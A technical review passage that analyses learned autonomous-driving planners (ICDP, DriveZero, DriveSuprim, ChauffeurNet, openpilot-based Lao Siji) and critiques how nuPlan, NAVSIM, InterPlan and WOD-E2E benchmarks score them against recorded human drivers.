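Nobody can count real trajectories like this, because in ICDP a path has 32 points over 3.2 seconds and up to 48 other road users have paths too. Selim and colleagues therefore train two networks to classify examples as recorded or made-up. The first takes as input the situation, the car's path and everyone else's paths. Its made-up examples combine a car path from the policy with the other road users' recorded paths. The second network takes only the situation and the car's path.

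The output of such a classifier is a logit, the log of the odds that an example is real. If both classes are equally common in training, a perfect classifier's logit equals the log of how much more often the example occurs among the real ones. With $\nu(e \mid s)$ for how often the policy proposes a path, the two logits are

$$g_J = \log\frac{p(e,a \mid s)}{\nu(e \mid s)\,p(a \mid s)}, \qquad g_E = \log\frac{p(e \mid s)}{\nu(e \mid s)},$$

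and subtracting them removes the policy's habits:

$$g_J - g_E = \log\frac{p(a \mid s,e)}{p(a \mid s)}.$$

Computing this for the recorded path and for the candidate, and subtracting again, removes $p(a \mid s)$ and leaves $\Delta_I$.

If the policy proposes braking 20% of the time and the van pulled in during 55 of the 100 recordings, the first and second classifiers' logits for braking are 1.59 and 1.10, a difference of 0.49. For keeping speed they are −3.78 and −0.69, a difference of −3.09. The gap between 0.49 and −3.09 is 3.58, as before. Both classifiers must train on the same proposals. If the second had trained on proposals split 50:50 between braking and keeping speed, the gap would have been 4.97.

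The calculation never predicts what the van would have done if the car had kept its speed. By contrast, the earlier *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) measures interaction using a model that forecasts one driver's path with and without another driver's path as input. Avoiding such forecasts has some appeal, because traffic models trained on logs are least reliable when the car deviates from its recorded behavior. *ReactSim-Bench* also finds that the models that best reproduce recorded traffic are not always the best at reacting.

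### What common support requires

The proof assumes that the real and made-up examples have common support, meaning that any example that can occur in one class can also occur in the other. The policy must have some chance of proposing each recorded path, and each path it proposes must appear in the log, at least occasionally, with each recorded behavior of the other drivers.

In the van example, the true ratio would be infinite without the single recording in which the driver kept speed and the van pulled in anyway. A trained network would still output some finite number in that case, which would depend on how long it trained and how it generalises from other scenes. The theorem therefore fails for pairings that never occurred, which are the ones it is most important for the constraint to catch.

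Estimation can also fail when two distributions rarely overlap. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves. If they are centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and we draw 100 points from each, there is a 76% chance that every point falls on its own curve's side of zero. A classifier can then separate the samples perfectly, and its fitted slope grows without limit, although the correct slope is 6.

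*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that such classifiers typically work when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie, is below about 20, and are often severely inaccurate well beyond that. Adding data improves them only slowly. Traffic may well exceed this limit. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) measured how far a model's forecast for one road user shifts once the model is given another's actual path. The divergence was above 50 for 45% of the pairs in scenes chosen for interaction, and for 28% in ordinary scenes. This makes exact recovery of $\Delta_I$ unlikely, although the measured divergence depends on the forecasting model and isn't the quantity that ICDP estimates. ICDP may not need exact recovery, because a classifier that gives odd pairings lower scores than normal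 ones would still steer the policy away from them.

### What the policy maximises

The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path. It first learns by cloning. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{LCB}}(s,\hat e) - \lambda_E C_E - \lambda_I C_I\big] - \lambda_{\text{BC}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}.$$

The policy gets $Q_{\text{LCB}}$, a pessimistic value equal to the mean of five critics' estimates minus one standard deviation. The critics share most of their network, and each estimates the future reward of the whole 3.2-second path. Estimates of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 would give about 8.6. The more the estimates for an unfamiliar path differ, the lower its value.

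$C_E$ penalises paths that are rare in the log. $C_I$ is the new term, $\max(\hat\Delta_I - \epsilon_I, 0)$, where $\hat\Delta_I$ is the classifiers' estimate of the shift and $\epsilon_I$ is a tolerance, so shifts within the tolerance add no penalty. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$, is the ordinary cloning error. $C_E$ has a weight of 0.3, and the other two terms have a weight of 1. Selim and colleagues update the diffusion model from these scores using a technique from their earlier paper, *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The technique needs value estimates only for finished paths.

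The reward for each tenth of a second is progress along the route, multiplied by factors for lane position, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort. A collision, or leaving the road by more than half a metre, replaces the reward for the whole path with −5 and cancels all later reward. The cancellation is much the larger loss, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the later reward adds up to nearly 100, assuming that faultless driving at the speed limit earns about 1 per step.

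This list closely resembles nuPlan's scoring rules, including a time-to-collision threshold of 0.95 seconds. Part of any gain over a clone may therefore come from training on rules similar to those used in the test.

The data also include 12,108 recovery paths that nobody drove, or 1.6% of the 744,832 examples. A program made them by shifting the car sideways or turning it, then joining it back to the recorded path two seconds later. The other vehicles in these examples don't react to the car's changed path.

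### Cloning, offline RL and the constraint

Selim and colleagues compared three versions of the planner with the same network design and training data: the clone, offline RL without the constraint, and the full method. The figures are means over ten checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training), followed by standard deviations. The log-replay scores are the ones given earlier.

| | Clone | Offline RL | ICDP | Log replay |
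|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, non-reactive | 89.8 ± 1.2 | 89.4 ± 1.7 | 91.3 ± 1.9 | 93.53 |
| Val14, reactive | 82.4 ± 1.1 | 83.4 ± 2.1 | 84.3 ± 2.0 | 80.32 |
| Test14-hard, non-reactive | 78.42 ± 0.69 | 78.75 ± 0.75 | 78.34 ± 1.03 | 85.96 |
| Test14-hard, reactive | 68.21 ± 0.95 | 70.07 ± 1.08 | 72.87 ± 2.01 | 68.80 |
| Test14-random, non-reactive | 91.98 ± 0.62 | 90.74 ± 0.70 | 93.33 ± 0.85 | 94.03 |
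| Test14-random, reactive | 82.71 ± 0.53 | 83.02 ± 1.08 | 86.34 ± 1.18 | 75.86 |

Offline RL alone improves little on the clone, scoring higher in all three reactive tests but lower in two of the three non-reactive ones. The full method has the highest mean score in five of the six tests. Its clearest gains over offline RL are in reactive traffic on the two Test14 sets, where it scores 2.8 and 3.3 points higher. On Test14-hard with non-reactive traffic, the three versions are indistinguishable.

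On reactive Test14-hard, the spreads overlap slightly (70.07 ± 1.08 and 72.87 ± 2.01). The overlap alone is no reason to dismiss the 2.8-point difference, which would be almost four times its standard error if the ten checkpoints were independent. But the checkpoints are 2,000 updates apart, so they cover only 18,000 updates of a run that can last 250,000, and a run that happened to go well would raise all ten scores. The spread shows how much a policy's score varies late in training, but it is weak evidence of how much a second run would differ. Selim and colleagues report no repeated runs.

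They also chose the two penalty weights by their average score on Test14-hard and Test14-random, the tests where ICDP's reactive gains look largest. On Val14, which they didn't use for this tuning, the reactive gain over offline RL is 0.9 points, with a spread of about 2.

The table also lacks a version of ICDP with the penalty $C_E$ but without $C_I$. That comparison would test the argument for ICDP, which is that looking only at the car's own path isn't enough. The table instead includes "unconstrained" offline RL, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement $C_E$ would have achieved alone. The closest substitute is a test of different weights for $C_I$, in which a weight of 1 did better than lower and higher weights.

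### Below the human in one kind of traffic, above in the other

ICDP scores below log replay in all three non-reactive tests, by 2.2, 7.6 and 0.7 points, and above it in all three reactive tests, by 4.0, 4.1 and 10.5. The reactive results are weak evidence that ICDP drives better than a human. Even the clone, trained without a reward, beats log replay in two of the three reactive tests, because the replayed human can't respond to traffic that has left its recorded course.

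*nuPlan-R* shows how much of the human's low score comes from the simulated traffic. When a learned traffic model replaces the IDM vehicles, the log-replay score rises from 68.80 to 85.85 on Test14-hard and from 75.86 to 94.25 on Test14-random. None of the eight planners in that comparison reaches either figure. The learned traffic may inflate the replayed human's score somewhat, since only the vehicles that interact most with the test car react and the rest repeat their recorded motion. Nobody has published a score for ICDP with the learned traffic, but its existing scores of 72.87 and 86.34 would be below the human's on both sets.

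Other planners score higher than ICDP in the original reactive tests. The rule-based PDM-Closed does so in all three. *CaRL*, whose policy was trained by driving in simulation, reports 90.6 on reactive Val14, against ICDP's 84.3. Selim and colleagues compare ICDP only with learned planners that have no rule-based correction step. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) lists two cloned planners with such a step, and both score less than a point above the human on non-reactive Val14 and Test14-random.

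Selim and colleagues report only total scores, so we can't tell whether ICDP crashes less than its clone or gains its points elsewhere. It may gain points by speeding less, since its reward discourages speeding. *Plan-R1* (2025) shows a scene in which the recorded driver speeds and two cloned planners do the same, while a planner further trained with rule-based rewards keeps to the limit.

### Obstacles, pedestrians and a snow-covered track

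The appendix adds results on InterPlan, a harder benchmark introduced in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024). InterPlan modifies nuPlan scenes by adding parked and crashed vehicles, roadworks, dense traffic, and pedestrians who step into the road as the test car approaches. A car scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision or gets stuck behind the obstacle.

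| | Jaywalkers | Dense traffic | Passing an obstacle | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICDP | 51.1 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 62.7 |
| Flow Planner | 43.6 | 67.2 | 73.0 | 61.8 |
| PLUTO | 25.5 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 58.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | 26.2 | 49.7 | 60.5 | 52.9 |

The other three planners are clones. ICDP's overall lead is less than a point. It does best with jaywalkers, which is the paper's closest thing to a direct safety result, though a score of 51 still implies many failures. With obstacles, it scores 21 points below Flow Planner. Selim and colleagues don't discuss that gap. The penalty on rare paths and the cloning term could both contribute, since few recorded drivers had to squeeze past a vehicle in their own lane. The researchers didn't test their own clone or the unconstrained version on InterPlan, so we can't tell how much the constraint contributed to any of these scores.

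Selim and colleagues also drove a full-size autonomous truck with ICDP on a snow-covered test track. In some trials another vehicle overtook or drove ahead of the truck, and in others the truck followed curved roads alone. They include pictures of these trials but don't report the number of runs or interventions, or compare ICDP with another planner or a human driver. They also don't explain what data the truck's policy learned from, even though nuPlan's recordings come from passenger vehicles. The trials show that the planner can run on a real truck, which is all the researchers claim for them.

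### Does the constraint block safer manoeuvres?

$\Delta_I$ is by definition large for a path that would change what other drivers do, whether the change is for better or worse. Selim and colleagues prove that when $\Delta_I$ is averaged over what the other drivers might have done after the recorded path, it equals the KL divergence between the distributions of their behaviour after the recorded path and after the candidate path.

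If the van had to stop hard at the end of its lane in one of the 39 recordings where the driver kept speed and the van waited, braking to let it in might have been safer. But the van waited in 97.5% of the cases where the driver kept speed and in only 10% of those where the driver braked, so the candidate "brake" gets a shift of $\log(0.975/0.10) = 2.28$.

The policy has no information about what the van will do next when it drives, so it learns from the average penalty over all 100 recordings. With no tolerance, that average is 1.94 for keeping speed and 0.89 for braking. The constraint therefore favours braking, and would do so by the same amount even if braking were more dangerous.

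Whether this helps depends on who was reacting to whom. If the van pulled in because the driver braked, the 40 drivers who kept speed are a fair sample of what happens when a car does so. The critic learns the right value from them, and the constraint only hinders the planner. But if the driver braked because the van was already indicating, and the log doesn't record indicators, the drivers who kept speed were mostly those who saw no indicator. This hidden confounder makes the critic overrate keeping speed, and the constraint helps by countering that error. Both cases produce the same table of counts, so the classifiers can't distinguish them. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that conditioning on an action doesn't by itself identify how the world would respond to an action nobody chose; that requires explicit causal assumptions.

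Selim and colleagues first state the constraint as a hard limit, but training uses a penalty, which a high enough estimated value can outweigh. On the reward scale above, the penalty for a shift of 2.28 is about equal to the reward for a quarter of a second of good driving. The planner should therefore choose a path that clearly avoids a crash if the critic scores that path accurately. The critic is least likely to do so for manoeuvres that are rare in the log.

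*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) uses a similar quantity for the opposite purpose. It estimates how far the car's plan would shift each neighbour's path and gives the policy this estimate to indicate where the car can negotiate for the right of way. Human drivers negotiate this way when they edge into a queue and wait for someone to let them in.

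InterPlan's dense-traffic scenes call for the same manoeuvre, and ICDP has the highest score there. This is only weak evidence that the constraint leaves such manoeuvres available, because a planner can evidently collect most of 70 points by staying in its lane. In the original 80-scene version of the benchmark, Hallgarten and colleagues gave PDM-Closed 62 points in dense traffic, although it can't change lanes and never reached its target lane. The later results probably come from a larger set of 335 scenes, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The share of lane changes that ICDP completed would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give it.

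## Scoring trajectories nobody drove: the NAVSIM benchmark and its human reference

The policies in the earlier experiments had to rely on a critic's estimate for any action that nobody took. Computed scores avoid much of that guesswork. A program can check thousands of undriven paths in one scene against the road and the recorded motion of other road users, so training can use a score for each path as well as the one example of what a human did.

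The drawback is the one Selim and colleagues tried to penalise. In scenes like theirs, the program moves the van across whether or not the car brakes, so a path that keeps its speed and moves into the space the van left gets full marks.

### A world on rails

Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, built a training method on this assumption. In a world on rails, the car's actions change only its own position and speed. They write that the assumption "clearly does not hold" in a simulator or on the road, but argue that a policy can still learn a good deal under it.

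It makes the backward calculation from the merge example practical in real scenes. Around the car, the program lays a grid of 96 by 96 squares, each a third of a metre wide, and allows four speeds and five headings in each square. That gives 184,320 possible states of the car. With 28 actions available in each, the program computes about 5.2 million values for a moment at which the recorded driver took one action. Starting from the last moment, it fills in

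$$Q_t(x,a) = r_t(x,a) + \gamma\, V_{t+1}\big(f(x,a)\big), \qquad V_t(x) = \max_a Q_t(x,a),$$

where $x$ is the car's state and $f$ is a small model of vehicle motion. The other road users enter only through the reward $r_t$, which depends on where they were at that moment. A network that receives camera images and the car's speed then learns to choose the actions with high values.

Here $Q$ is calculated, so the highest value is no longer likely to be an overestimate for an unfamiliar action, and the method needs no pessimism. A policy can still exploit errors in the values, which now come mainly from the reward and the assumption that other road users don't react to the car. More data doesn't remove these errors.

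Chen and colleagues tested the policy in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator in which traffic does react. The training data was about 69 hours of recordings from an autopilot with access to the simulator's internal state, and the method ignored the autopilot's steering and throttle. On CARLA's public leaderboard the policy scored 31.4, against 25.0 for the previous leader, which had learned by trial and error from 40 times as much data. Most of the gain came from completing more of the route. Route completion rose from 47.0% to 57.7%, and the infraction score, where higher means fewer violations, rose from 0.52 to 0.56. An older cloned policy had a better infraction score, 0.73, but completed only 17.5% of the route. All these comparisons are with other learned policies, so they don't show whether the policy drove better than the autopilot.

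### How NAVSIM computes a score

The benchmark paper *NAVSIM* (2024) uses the same assumption for testing. A policy receives up to a second and a half of sensor data and commits to a path for the next four seconds. The simulator then moves the car along it as in nuPlan's non-reactive test. The score for the scene is

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}.$$

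- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- **DAC** (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road surface.
- **TTC** is 0 if the time to collision falls below a threshold at any point.
- **C** (comfort) depends on acceleration and jerk.
- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the nuPlan tests, could cover.

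The main test set, navtest, has about 12,000 scenes, and researchers report averages multiplied by 100.

The short horizon removes some of the distortions of replayed traffic. In the earlier example, the replayed car took six seconds to hit the slower test car, and a NAVSIM scene ends after four. But the scoring, like nuPlan's, ignores collisions from behind, so a policy has little reason to watch the traffic behind it. A network with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8, while UniAD, a much larger network with cameras all round, scored 83.4. *NAVSIM* suggests that ignoring these collisions is one reason the smaller network did as well.

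The NAVSIM researchers ran 151 planners in nuPlan's simulator to check the score against closed-loop driving. The score tracked the closed-loop results better than distance from the human path did. But the researchers warn that a high score doesn't always mean good closed-loop driving, because the test leaves out reactions and compounding errors. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models, repeats the warning.

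### Learning from the scores

In *ZTRS*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-based policy only on computed scores, without imitation. The policy chooses among 16,384 candidate trajectories made by grouping the human trajectories in nuPlan, so each candidate resembles something a person did, though usually in a different scene. Scoring every candidate in each of the 103,000 training scenes gives about 1.7 billion scores.

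The reward is the extended NAVSIM score, which adds terms for driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans. Training follows the gradient

$$\sum_{a} \Psi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\Psi$ is the score after a correction for jumpy plans and a rescaling. The sum runs over every candidate. Suppose there are only three, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 0 (a collision), 0.9 and 1.0. The policy's average score is 0.37. Each candidate's logit, the number that the network turns into a probability, changes in proportion to its probability times its distance from that average, which gives −0.22, +0.16 and +0.06. The policy becomes less likely to choose the colliding path, although nobody ever drove it.

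The full method, which learned from every candidate in each scene, scored 85.3, while a version that learned from one sampled candidate at a time scored 75.0. Copying the single best-scoring candidate in each scene reached 76.7, because many candidates score almost equally well and one label per scene doesn't show the pattern in their scores.

The policy that copied the human scored 86.2, slightly higher than the one that learned only from rewards. It also collided less often, with a no-collision score of 98.5 compared with 97.8. The recorded human scores 90.3 on this version of the test. With a larger image network, the reward-only policy also reached 86.2, about four points below the human. So computed scores can nearly replace human examples, but in this experiment they did not make the policy safer than either the human or an imitator.

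*DriveSuprim*, by Yao, Li and colleagues, does better with a hybrid approach that keeps an imitation loss and adds a second round of scoring. The network first ranks 8,192 candidates, and a second stage compares the best 256 more closely. The first round mostly teaches the network to reject absurd paths, while the second focuses on reasonable-looking paths that differ in small but important ways. Only 18% of the human trajectories turn by more than 30 degrees, so Yao and colleagues also rotate the camera views to create more turns. The planner scores 93.5 on the original NAVSIM test.

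They also examined what a perfect choice among the network's highest-ranked candidates would achieve:

| Best of | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 96.2 | 86.5 | 91.9 |
| Top 4 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 89.6 | 94.5 |
| Top 16 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Top 256 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 98.7 |
| Recorded human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

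A path that passes every safety check is almost always among the 256, but it is hard to recognise from camera images without the other road users' future positions, which the scoring program has. Ideal selection would match the human on collisions and road departures, score a tenth of a point lower on time to collision, and do better only on the progress metric. These figures don't support Yao and colleagues' conclusion that ideal selection could surpass human demonstrations on the safety-critical metrics.

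### Why the recorded human never collides

Both multipliers are 1 for the human, so the total score equals the weighted average. With comfort at 99.9, that is $(5 \times 100 + 2 \times 99.9 + 5 \times 87.5)/12 \approx 94.8$.

The human's three perfect safety scores over 12,000 scenes follow from how the researchers chose the scenes. They removed scenes in which a car that simply kept its speed and heading would score above 0.8, because those are too easy, and scenes in which the human scores below 0.8. A collision caps the score at 0.5, a time-to-collision failure caps it at $7/12$, or 0.58, and leaving the road brings it to 0, so no scene in which the human has any of these failures can stay in the test.

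The filter was justified because many of the human's apparent failures come from bad annotations, such as a box drawn too large around a parked car, and because it ensures that each scene has at least one acceptable solution. But it removes all the human's safety failures while keeping much of the slowness, since a scene stays in the test with human progress as low as 52% if the human's record is otherwise perfect. Before filtering, the human's average was 91.

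A policy can therefore only equal the human's safety scores on navtest, and the one sizeable opening for a higher total is progress. Take a planner that matches the human on time to collision and comfort, has a progress score of 92.5, stays on the road, and hits another road user in 2% of scenes. Its score is

$$0.98 \times \frac{5 \times 100 + 2 \times 99.9 + 5 \times 92.5}{12} \approx 94.9.$$

This planner outscores a human who never collides. The test set covers about 13 hours of driving, so the planner would collide every three or four minutes. A planner with perfect progress could collide in 5% of scenes and still match the human's score.

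The same trade-off affects any policy that learns from the scores. When a pedestrian at the kerb might step out, keeping speed gets full marks if the pedestrian stays put and zero if the car hits them. Slowing enough to lose 20% of the progress lowers the score by $0.2 \times 5/12$, or 8.3 points out of 100, whether or not the pedestrian steps out. If slowing always avoids the collision, a policy that maximises the expected score should keep its speed unless the chance of hitting the pedestrian exceeds 8.3%. No sensible driver would accept that risk. In most of these recordings the score doesn't reflect the danger, because the scoring program checks only what the pedestrian actually did.

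### The first planners to outscore the human

*DriveZero*, the Xiaomi report of September 2026, presents two planners that score above 94.8. DriveRL learned by driving in a simulator built from nuPlan's logs, and it receives the exact positions of other road users. DriveZero uses cameras and learned from paths that DriveRL generated. A version called DriveZero-Scale also trained on 237,000 simulated scenes. The table also includes TransFuser, an older cloned planner. The last column shows roughly what each planner would score if it made as much progress as the human, found by subtracting $5/12$ of its lead in progress or adding $5/12$ of its deficit.

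| | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | Score | At the human's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| DriveRL | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 91.5 | 95.8 | 94.1 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 | 93.2 |
| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 | 92.5 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 91.9 |
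| TransFuser | 97.7 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 | 83.9 |

DriveRL scores 1.0 point higher than the human because it makes more progress. The extra progress is worth 1.7 points, and DriveRL scores slightly lower on everything else, so the human would lead if progress were equal. In a scene where PDM-Closed could cover 40 metres in four seconds, average progress would take the human 35 metres and DriveRL 36.6.

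Xiaomi's researchers describe DriveZero-Scale as, to their knowledge, the first end-to-end model (one that goes from sensor data straight to a planned path) to outperform the human driver on navtest. This is true of its total score. Two planners from 2025 had already reached totals of 94.9, according to a table in *Driving on Registers*, but each used the true scores to pick the best of several outputs, which the test doesn't allow. They too owed their totals to progress, on which they scored 93.9 and 94.1. For DriveRL, the Xiaomi team claims "near-human safety" with substantially higher efficiency, and the sub-scores support this. The claim in the report's abstract that the camera planner surpasses the human driver is easier to misread as a claim about safety.

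DriveZero-Scale's half-point lead is also small for a single comparison. When the NAVSIM researchers trained TransFuser three times with different random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.56.

DriveZero-Scale's no-collision score of 99.2 means it had at-fault collisions in roughly 100 to 190 of the 12,000 scenes, depending on how many were with static objects. It also failed the time-to-collision check in about 320 scenes.

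These figures don't establish that the planners are more dangerous than people, either. The filter removed scenes with annotation errors along the human's path, but errors to either side of it can remain, so a planner that takes a different path may hit a badly drawn box that the human passed at a distance. Replayed traffic can cause other false collisions. A fair comparison would need correct annotations and scenes chosen without regard to how the human performed.

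PDM-Closed is a questionable reference for measuring progress. *NAVSIM* treats the distance PDM-Closed could cover as an approximate upper bound on safe progress. But in the test itself, PDM-Closed covers 99.9% of that distance while scoring only 94.6 on collisions and 89.9 on time to collision. The human driver may therefore have lost some of the 12.5 missing progress points by driving cautiously.

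NAVSIM's second version adds a harder test, Navhard. It starts with 244 recorded scenes and continues with 4,164 synthetic ones, which show the surroundings from positions the recorded car wasn't in. Nobody drove the synthetic scenes, so they have no human score for comparison. DriveZero-Scale scores 57.1 on Navhard, PDM-Closed 56.6 and DriveRL 55.6. The most useful comparison is between the two camera planners, which are versions of the same planner. The extra simulated data made the planner safer, raising its no-collision score in the synthetic scenes from 90.5 to 94.6, but lowered its progress score from 81.2 to 76.2.

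Changing how a planner weighs the predicted sub-scores of its candidates can also make it more cautious. *Driving on Registers* compares a version that uses NAVSIM's standard weights with one whose weights were tuned for the harder test. The tuned version chose shorter, less aggressive paths and performed better on the synthetic scenes.

### Where people disagree with the rules

Covering more ground than the human can be better or worse, depending on why the human held back. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected NAVSIM scenes in which the human loses points for driving slowly or straying from the centre of the lane. It paired each human path with an alternative from a fixed set of trajectories, and one annotator chose the better path in 1,166 test pairs, with the two paths in random order.

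In 503 of these pairs, the alternative made much more progress and both paths were perfect in every other respect, so the rules gave the alternative the higher score. The annotator preferred the human's path in 304 of them, or 60.4%. Song and colleagues attribute many of these choices to justified caution, but in the other 199 pairs the annotator thought the human could reasonably have gone faster.

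In the other 663 pairs, one trajectory makes more progress and the other keeps its lane better. Typically, the human moves half a metre or more off centre to get round a stopped vehicle, while the alternative stays in its lane and falls behind. In the extended score, failing the lane-keeping check lowers the weighted average by $2/16$, and a 20-point loss of progress lowers it by half as much. Staying in the lane therefore scores higher unless the difference in progress exceeds 40 points. In some pairs, the human stays in the lane and the alternative leaves it. The annotator chose the human in 608 of the 663 pairs, or 91.7%.

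Across both groups, the human's path won in 912 of 1,166 pairs, or 78%. Song and colleagues trained a vision-language model to make the same judgements. Its choices matched the annotator's 76% of the time, slightly less often than always picking the human's path would have, though the model isn't told which path that is. The annotator was the paper's main author, who also discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. The alternatives came from a fixed set, so the 60.4% doesn't estimate how often people would prefer the human to DriveRL. It does show that a higher progress score is poor evidence of better driving in scenes where the human was slow.

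*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and drops the recorded path as the standard. The Waymo dataset contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations such as debris on the road, sudden cut-ins and a flock of birds. In the validation set, expert raters give each of three possible five-second paths a mark from 0 to 10, and at least one must get more than 6. A planner scores well if its path is close to one that the raters liked, whether or not the recorded driver took it.

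They object that NAVSIM's rules fail in exactly these situations. The time to collision with a flock of birds is hard to define. A car that puts two wheels off the road to avoid a crash scores zero, even if the manoeuvre was sensible. A policy trained on NAVSIM's scores would therefore learn to avoid some manoeuvres that could make it safer than its demonstrators.

Song and colleagues point out that ratings are expensive and that, without a public rubric, the difference between a 7 and an 8 is unclear. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists two planners with 7.84 and 7.86 on the hidden test. These scores show how close the planners came to well-rated paths, but not whether they drove better than the person or system in the recording. To judge that, raters would have to compare each planner's path directly with the recorded one. A planner's score also depends on the closest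 of the three rated paths, so a manoeuvre that is safer than all three but unlike any of them would probably score worse than a copy of the best.

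## Recovering from positions no recorded driver was in: openpilot in reconstructed scenes

Most paths that NAVSIM scores begin where the recorded car was, in its lane and pointing the right way. When a policy drifts, it soon has to plan from positions that careful drivers seldom reach, and their logs contain few examples of how to recover. Engineers can invent such positions and add them to the log, or they can let the policy drive in a simulator and correct it wherever it ends up.

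### Moving the recorded car sideways

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, took the first approach at Waymo. They had about 60 days of recorded human driving, but a network trained to imitate it still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. Their network receives a drawn map of the scene instead of camera images, so they could easily move the car within it. They shifted the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve that led back to the original end point.

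Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these because the log contained no collisions. They also added a penalty for overlap,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,O(x,y),$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the map in pixels, $B$ is the predicted probability that the car covers a pixel, and $O$ is 1 where another road user is and 0 elsewhere. On human driving this penalty is close to zero once the network imitates well, so it teaches very little. The altered paths keep it active. Since the network shouldn't copy a path into a parked car, the final version also switched off imitation for a random half of the examples and trained on the penalties alone.

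In 20 simulated runs, the car approached a bend off-centre and misaligned. The plain clone never recovered, a clone that also trained on altered paths recovered in half of the runs, and the final version recovered in all of them. The final version also drove a real car, though Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planners.

### Driving first and correcting afterwards

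The designer of such a method has to guess which errors the policy will make. Dataset aggregation (DAgger) avoids this by letting the policy drive and make its own errors. A teacher labels each position the policy reaches with a better action, and the policy is retrained on all the data gathered so far.

The company comma.ai uses a similar method to train openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that steers and follows traffic while the driver stays responsible. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulators built from openpilot users' recordings. One uses estimated depth to shift the recorded images to a new viewpoint. The other is a world model, here a network that generates the next video frame from earlier frames and the car's motion. The teacher is a network that also receives images and positions from a few seconds later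 in the log, so it can plan a path that ends where the human ended up.

In each of 24 tests, the policy started slightly off a sensible lane position and had to settle into it. The version trained only on recordings passed 5 tests, while the versions trained in either simulator passed all 24. Both simulator-trained versions then went to a group of 500 users for about two months. People used them for 28% and 30% of driving time, but usage is weak evidence about safety, and it is the only measure reported.

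### How Lao Siji corrects openpilot

In *Lao Siji* (Chinese slang for an experienced driver), Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a shipped openpilot model. That model keeps its lane and follows the car ahead, but it doesn't take a route as input and can't turn at junctions. They froze its image network, added inputs for the route and the car's own motion, and trained about 5% of the parameters.

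Training began with human logs. The policy then drove in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes and renders camera images from wherever the car goes. The policy made one pass through 1,031 scenes from nuPlan and four through 719 scenes from an NVIDIA dataset. After each pass, training restarted from the shipped weights with all the samples collected so far. Gao and colleagues kept only the positions the policy reached before its first failure in each scene.

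The teacher is a program with access to the map. It draws a path back to the lane centre, shifted by up to half a metre to match where the human drove within the lane. It tries to complete the return in 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, and picks the shortest time that keeps sideways acceleration within 4 m/s². On a straight road, for a car that starts parallel to the lane at a distance $d$ from the target line, the peak acceleration of such a curve over time $T$ is

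$$a_{\max} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{3}}\,\frac{d}{T^2}.$$

A car 3 metres from the human driver's path would need to accelerate at 4.3 m/s² to return in 2 seconds, so the teacher would allow 2.5 seconds, which requires 2.8 m/s². The teacher gives no target if the car is more than 5 metres from that path or more than 60 degrees off its direction, or if the return path passes an obstacle more closely than the human did. Two of the five passes used no target paths, only penalties, mainly for coming within 0.3 metres of a road edge or another vehicle.

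All of this concerns steering. The teacher never trains the policy to slow down, and it sometimes trains it to speed up, because the benchmark penalises slow driving. When the finished policy drives, hand-written rules set the speed, using the shipped model's estimate of the vehicle ahead.

### A score that cannot exceed the human's

A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, or strays at least 4 metres from its route corridor. Otherwise the score is $\min(p/0.8,\,1)$, where $p$ is the car's progress as a share of the human's. A car that covers 60% of the human's distance gets 0.75, and one that covers 80% or more gets 1. Therefore, no policy can outscore a human who drove without fault. The score doesn't account for traffic lights.

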